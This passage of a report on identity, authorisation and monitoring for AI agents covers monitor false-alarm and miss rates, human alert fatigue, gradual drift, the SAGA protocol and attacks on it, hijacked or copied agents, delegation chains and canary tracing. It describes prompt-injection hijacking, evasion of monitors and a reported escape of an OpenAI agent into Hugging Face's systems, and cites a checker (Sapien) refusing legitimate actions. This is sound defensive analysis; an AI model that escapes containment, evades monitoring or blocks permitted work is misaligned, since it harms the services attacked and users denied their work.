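Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching the last few attackers. If the monitoring in the first row caught every hostile session, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 16 to 17 percent. If it flagged 1 percent of honest sessions instead of 5, that share would rise to 49 percent. But fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Auto mode's quick first filter flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of overreaching ones. A slower second check cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent.

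If a check wrongly refuses 0.4 percent of harmless requests and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 harmless requests that are checked during a long task has a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

Automatic blocking is hard to justify when five alarms in six are false and each one ends a session. The service would cut off 495 honest customers to stop 95 attackers, and it would probably cut off honest agents with unusual jobs repeatedly. A milder response does less harm when the alarm is false. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, so the agent can look for a safer way to continue. Shajari would reduce authority in steps. A trading agent in a disrupted market might first face smaller limits, then need approval for each order, and finally only give advice. For a hotel, holding a payment for ten minutes does less damage than cancelling a booking.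 Refusal may still be worth the false alarms for actions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a guest list.

If people reviewed every alarm, the 590 alarms would take about 49 hours at five minutes each, and the reviewers would soon learn that most of them are false. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

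Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an artificial setting with nothing of their own at stake, so people may be more careful in real work. But if the reviewers of the 590 alarms did no better than the testers, they would stop only about 13 of the 95 attackers. Fleming and colleagues recognise the danger of alert fatigue and want the reviewer's screen to show why each case was referred. That should help, though the number of referrals probably matters more.

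Adding a second automatic reviewer can block many lawful requests while preventing few wrongful approvals. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models approve an action under valid permission and refuse the same action without it. For example, a refund may be lawful while a delegation is active but forbidden once someone revokes the delegation. Two of eight systems judged all 160 such cases correctly. The researchers then required both systems to agree on 1,215 requests from existing access-control software. Compared with using the better system alone, this prevented one wrongful approval but rejected 171 more lawful requests.

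### Slow drift, honest changes and newcomers

Wang and colleagues rely on "abrupt deviations" as a warning sign, but the foreign agent in their example moves gradually from ordinary questions to classified ones. Suppose a service flags any agent that requests over 10 percent more records than it did the week before. An agent that requests 5 percent more each week is never flagged, yet after a year it is requesting more than twelve times as many. Comparing each week with the first would catch this agent, but it would also flag honest customers whose business grows.

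A firm limit on sensitive data works better against gradual requests, because the service refuses access to classified files however slowly the requests build up to them. It works whether or not the operator planned the shift from the start. Answers that are harmless individually but reveal a secret in combination are harder to control, because the service has to remember what it has already disclosed, perhaps over many sessions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one system, GAAP, that keeps such a history across tasks. But according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current agent software generally does not keep the long-term records of behaviour needed to detect drift.

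A legitimate change of task causes the opposite problem, since it may look exactly like a sudden deviation. When the environmental agent starts asking for confidential maps, the service cannot tell from its behaviour whether its operator reassigned it or somebody hijacked it. The service needs a signed instruction from a person with authority to change the task. The agent's word is not enough. Shavit's simulated takeovers showed that checking whether its new actions fit its new instructions is not enough either. Wang and colleagues are therefore right to want a fresh identity check at this point, but it should cover whoever ordered the change as well as the agent.

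Smaller mismatches can also block legitimate work. One of Sapien's policies looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury". In the *AgentDojo* tests, Sapien refused an action in 20 tasks, and 11 of those tasks failed.

A service has no past behaviour to compare a new agent's actions with. The false Chris benefited from a similar gap when he reached Ash through a private channel with no history. A service could compare a new agent with others that do similar work, but this would count against honest agents with unusual jobs. It could also give every new agent little access at first and add more over time, but this delays honest agents and favours patient attackers. Established agents can pose a similar problem. Shajari notes that a new model or new tools may invalidate the evidence that justified an agent's authority,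 even though its name and credentials stay the same.

Rules based on the sensitivity of data or the origin of an instruction work without a record of the agent's past behaviour. The hotel can require extra approval for access to passport numbers whether the agent is new or has been familiar for years. Such rules are therefore a better starting point than behavioural monitoring in a market where many agents are unfamiliar.

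### The privacy cost of watching behaviour

An agent's behaviour reveals a lot about its principal. A record of what the traveller's assistant does could show where she sleeps, which doctors she visits and how much she can afford. AEGIS records which files an agent opens, which programs it runs and which connections it makes, by default once a second. A research centre may accept that on its own computers, but a traveller might object if every hotel and airline kept such a log. The logs would also attract thieves, as Cloudflare's support records did.

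Sharing warnings between companies makes monitoring more useful and more intrusive. If a hotel warns an airline that an assistant is behaving oddly, both must be able to recognise it, which defeats the purpose of the separate pseudonyms that personhood credentials provide. A false alarm at one company could then count against an honest traveller at others.

NIST's digital identity guidelines make session monitoring optional, but an organisation that uses it must assess the privacy risks of the records it keeps. NIST's *Privacy Considerations* add that asking for consent is appropriate only if users could reasonably be expected to assess and accept the risk. Few travellers could judge what a year of their assistant's activity would reveal, so a consent box ticked at registration seems a weak justification for keeping those records.

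Services can limit the intrusion on privacy by storing counts instead of content and by deleting records as early as the threat allows. A hotel that wants to stop an agent from reading 500 guest records in one evening can keep a counter and erase it the next morning. A government agency worried about an agent that spaces its questions over a year has to keep a year of records on every agent that queries it, including the honest ones.

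## Enforcing access rules when no one controls all the agents

A hotel can stop its own agent from opening a 500th guest record because the hotel issued the agent's credentials and runs the record system. It has less power over the traveller's assistant, which another company operates. The hotel can refuse the assistant access but cannot shut it down, and it largely depends on the other company for evidence of what the assistant is.

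The table shows who holds the main powers in each of the three settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish.

| Setting | Who issues identities | Who can refuse access | Who can revoke an identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The organisation, at all its systems | The organisation |
| Several under agreed rules | Each member, or a service they share | Each member at its own systems, and the shared platform for everyone | The issuer, while the platform can expel a member |
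| Open internet | Anyone, including an agent's own operator | Each service, only for itself | The issuer, if there is one, with no reliable way to notify everyone |

### From one company to the open internet

Reid and colleagues describe the technology for linking each agent to an accountable owner within one organisation as mature. Many organisations do not use it, however. *AI Identity* cites figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, the organisation cannot revoke it for one without cutting off the other nine.

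A company can also be wrong about which setting it is in. A hotel may build a booking service for human guests and consider it an internal system. Once a guest sends an AI assistant to use it, the system includes an agent that the hotel does not govern.

When several organisations accept common rules, each can still change its own agent's permissions, but it may not be able to undo what the agent has already agreed to. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The seller is relying on the deal, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again before the final commitment would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time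 to cancel.

On the open internet, operators can create identifiers for their own agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* uses decentralised identifiers, which an operator derives from a public key without asking a registrar. A hotel can use one to recognise the same key on a later visit, but not to find out who holds that key. The paper assumes that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost.

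A credential from a trusted issuer could supply the missing link, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer for agents. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates they need for encrypted connections until Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Nobody has taken on that role for agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to the agents they host, but they have no incentive to do so for agents that people run themselves.

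Revocation is also harder without a central service, because the issuer does not know everyone who might accept the credential. The issuer can instead make credentials expire quickly, but an agent that works for weeks then has to keep renewing them. Any service can still refuse an agent, but the agent's operator can return with a new identifier.

### How SAGA controls contact between agents

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) describe and test a system in which users who may not know each other all rely on one central service, the Provider. They designed it for agents that run on people's own devices, but a hotel could use the same steps.

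Each user first registers with the Provider under an email address. An outside service confirms that the user is a real person, and a certificate authority certifies the user's public key. The user then registers each agent by creating its keys, signing a record of its device, network address and long-term public keys, and uploading the record with a batch of one-time keys. The Provider verifies the signatures, checks that no other agent has the same name or address, and adds its own signature.

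The user also sets rules for who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each contact may receive. In the paper's example, the rules allow 15 keys for Alice's calendar agent, 10 for any calendar agent at her company and 25 for any agent there. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules but gets 15 keys because the most specific rule applies. The Provider refuses any agent that matches no rule.

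Suppose the traveller's assistant wants to contact the hotel's agent. It asks the Provider, which checks the hotel's rules, reduces the assistant's remaining allowance by one, and returns the hotel agent's address with a one-time key. The assistant then verifies the hotel's signatures and opens an encrypted connection.

The two agents then use the Diffie-Hellman method to compute a secret that they never send. If the assistant's private key is *a* and the hotel agent's one-time private key is *h*, their public keys are *g*ᵃ and *g*ʰ, calculated modulo a large prime. Each agent raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key, and both get the same result:

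(*g*ʰ)ᵃ = (*g*ᵃ)ʰ = *g*ᵃʰ

The hotel's agent derives an encryption key from this result and uses it to encrypt a token for the assistant. The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests, and the assistant's public key. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the hotel's agent checks that it belongs to the assistant, has not expired and has requests left. The Provider takes no part in this conversation, and the assistant contacts it again only when it needs a new token.

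Syros and colleagues describe each token as covering one task, but the token contains no list of permitted actions. SAGA therefore controls who may contact the hotel's agent, for how long and how often, but another mechanism has to stop the assistant from asking for the guest list.

### What the checks cost

Registration took the Provider 194 milliseconds for a user and 213 for an agent, and each registers only once. Checking a token took about a quarter of a millisecond. The largest recurring cost is the trip to the Provider for a new one-time key. For *m* requests, with *Q* requests allowed per token, the total delay is

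(*t*ₙ + *t*ₖ) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where *t*ₙ is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, *t*ₖ is the time for the cryptography, about 7 milliseconds, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds, 100 requests at ten per token add 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds per request.

Syros and colleagues also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, prepare an expense report and write a blog post. They calculated the delay for agents in Asia and Europe with a Provider in the western United States. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took 28 to 365 seconds, less than 0.6 percent even for the shortest. The delay is therefore a weak objection to this kind of control. A larger *Q* would reduce it further but would also let a hijacked agent do more before its token ran out.

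### Hijacked agents, copies and shared keys

SAGA does not detect when someone hijacks the traveller's assistant. The attacker can use the assistant's existing tokens and contact any agent whose rules admit the assistant. SAGA only guarantees that this access runs out. If the hotel allows the assistant ten one-time keys and each token covers ten requests, the attacker can make at most 100 requests before the hotel has to renew the allowance. This limit helps against someone who wants to copy thousands of records, but one request may be enough to steal a passport number.

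An agent cannot register a copy of itself, because only users can register agents. The copy can still use the original's keys and permissions. The same applies if a dishonest agent gives its keys to another agent. In both cases, the second agent gains no permissions that the original lacked, and the two share the original's remaining allowance.

Syros and colleagues add that this shared access ends when the owner deactivates the original. But the hotel's agent checks tokens without contacting the Provider, so a deactivation may not take effect until the current token expires, unless the Provider also notifies the hotel.

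The paper's claim that registration prevents Sybil attacks seems too strong. One user can register many agents, and SAGA counts each agent's allowance separately, even though the Provider knows who owns each one. If a rule gives each of a user's agents 100 one-time keys, 50 agents can request 5,000 in total, as long as the supply lasts.

SAGA rejected seven of the eight kinds of misbehaviour tested, including expired tokens, tokens issued to another agent and attempts to register without a human. In the eighth test, it accepted a malicious agent with a valid token until the token's limits stopped the agent. The tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but they do not measure how often an attacker could get a valid token by deceiving a user into changing a contact rule, which the paper identifies as a possible attack.

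### Who checks the Provider

SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it sees. Even an honest Provider learns which agents try to contact each other, so it might learn that the traveller's assistant has contacted a clinic. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes SAGA as strong within one administrative domain but objects that it relies on a kind of trusted party that a wider network may lack.

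*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens if part of the Provider becomes malicious. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA. The researchers carried out 16 attacks on their own test system. A malicious Provider could register users without checking their identity, leak private data, ignore an order to revoke an agent, block permitted contacts or allow forbidden ones.

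Signatures limit some of this, because the assistant can verify that the hotel signed its agent's address and keys. That protection depends on a certificate authority independent of the Provider, because a dishonest company that ran both could vouch for a false key. In the original SAGA tests, the certificate authority was part of the Provider.

Laws and colleagues tested three main remedies. The strongest runs several copies of the Provider and requires enough of them to agree on every decision. Four copies can tolerate one malicious copy, but the system handled only about 1 percent as many requests as ordinary SAGA. Monitoring, which compares the requests that reach the Provider with the changes in its database, kept about 95 percent of the original capacity. Auditing, in which users' own agents send test requests and check the answers, kept about 85 percent.

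In a one-minute test, monitoring detected every attack the researchers introduced, after a short delay. Auditing works by sampling, so it can miss individual attacks, but it is likely to catch a Provider that cheats often. Neither method can recover data that has already leaked.

The choice also depends on who might be dishonest. If an intruder has broken into one machine, several copies or a monitor run by the Provider's owner can help. These offer little protection if the company that owns the Provider is dishonest and runs all of them, but audits by the agents' owners would still be useful. Competing companies could run the copies instead, but they would first have to agree on how to do it.

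### One credential, many running copies

*AI Identity* points out that someone can copy an agent's program, model or key any number of times, and the copies are cryptographically indistinguishable. A credential may show which company's agent is calling, but not which running copy.

Suppose the hotel runs 200 copies of its agent to serve 200 guests, and all of them use one key. The traveller's assistant verifies the key and sends her passport number to the copy that answers. The key passes this check even if a prompt injection has hijacked that copy, or if a thief has copied the key and is running a false hotel agent elsewhere. If the number later leaks, the hotel's records may show only that "the hotel's agent" received it. The hotel can revoke the key, but that cuts off all 200 copies.

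Within the hotel's own systems, SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, is a good partial solution. It can give each copy its own short-lived credential after checking facts such as which program is running and on which machine. The hotel could then shut out one copy and leave the other 199 working. A key held in hardware would also be hard to use from a thief's computer.

The traveller's assistant benefits only if it can verify these credentials too. It needs a reason to trust the hotel's issuing service, and the hotel has to report promptly which copies it has revoked. A verified copy may still misuse the number.

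### A delegation chain that the bank cannot check

The hotel's agent now asks a payment agent at a third company to charge the traveller. If the hotel's agent has wrongly raised her 500-euro limit to 800, a bank that sees only a valid token from the payment company may pay the full 800.

*AI Identity* reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain verify the authority back to the person who gave it. One reason is that no widely used token format carries separate proof of each step. OAuth Token Exchange can list the assistant and the hotel's agent as earlier actors, but without a signature from each, so the bank has to rely on the service that issued the final token.

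Companies also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. The assistant may have written "three nights, at most 500 euros", while the hotel's token contains only "booking payment". Even if the bank receives both, its software may not be able to determine whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

SAGA does not solve this, because each of its tokens covers only one pair of agents. The assistant's token for the hotel's agent and the hotel agent's token for the payment agent can both be valid without being linked. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes identity cards, permissions that can only shrink and signed records that protocols such as A2A could carry, but this is a conceptual design.

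For now, the simplest solution may be to shorten the chain. The traveller's assistant could authorise the bank directly to pay the hotel up to 500 euros, so the bank would not need to interpret the hotel's permissions. This works for a single payment but becomes cumbersome if the hotel has to pay several subcontractors whose names the traveller does not know.

### Tracing an agent to an account

An agent may do harm without presenting a credential that identifies its owner. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its tests. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

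The paper proposes a faster way to make this connection. Most capable agents use a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it, and the company that can see the account doesn't see the harm. An authorised investigator places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, then asks the model company to search its logs for that signal within a short period. A match leads to the agent's session and the account behind it.

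For example, a scam agent might write to the traveller in the hotel's name. The messaging platform's abuse team could reply with an unusual reference code, then ask model companies which account sent that code to one of their models a few seconds later.

Chocron and colleagues report that exact codes give near-perfect detection when the operator is not trying to avoid it. A malicious operator could remove the code by rewriting incoming messages before the model sees them. For such cases, the researchers use features of the content that the agent needs for its work, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing these features also makes the agent worse at its task. They report that this method still works against operators who adapt to it.

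These results apply once an investigator has placed a signal and the right company searches its logs. The harm may be over by then, or nobody may know which company to ask. The method also requires model companies to keep searchable records of what their customers' agents read. It does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. The researchers also assume that the model company is honest.

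The trace leads to an account, which may not lead directly to the responsible person. A fraudster may have opened it under a false name. If a travel company serves thousands of customers through one account, it still has to work out which customer's agent was involved. If a prompt injection hijacked an honest customer's agent, the trace leads to the customer, not the attacker. The model company could still warn the customer or stop the agent, which may be the most urgent need.

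### Official standards in late 2026

Standards for identifying software and limiting its access are well established, but those made for agents are mostly unfinished. The table draws on NIST's August post and the review in *AI Identity*.

| Standard or document | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives a program limited access to an account | Published |
| SPIFFE | Identifies running software | Published |
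| DPoP | Ties a token to a key | Published |
| Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, from the web standards body W3C | Let an agent carry signed claims between services | Published, but without a widely trusted issuer for agents |
| WIMSE | Carries software identities across several systems | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Pass limits on permission along a chain of calls | In development |
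| AIMS | Combines existing standards into an identity system for agents | Individual draft |
| NISTIR 8587 | Advises organisations on protecting tokens | Draft |
| Agent authenticators from the FIDO Alliance | Tie an agent's credential to its user | Early work |

AIMS is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. When *AI Identity* reviewed it in April, its security section was still only a placeholder. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has a finished standard called CIBA that lets an agent request approval on the user's phone long after she has logged in. *AI Identity* doubts that this can work for large numbers of agent actions, since a person has to answer each request.

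Some companies already use these technologies, although the standards are incomplete. According to *AI Identity*, the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. Reid and colleagues report the January 2026 launch in Australia of Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. Each deployment is evidence that its own arrangement works, but neither gives unrelated agents a common way to verify each other.

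NIST is still gathering evidence for its own guidance. In February it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), with questions that will shape a demonstration project. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST also ran a separate enquiry into agent security, and a group at the OpenID Foundation replied in March with *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). In August, NIST said it planned to release further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications.

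According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one question in the concept paper is whether to tie an agent's identity to hardware, software or an organisation's boundaries. A single identity for the whole organisation would cover all 200 of the hotel's copies, while one tied to hardware could distinguish the machines they run on, but not two copies on the same machine.
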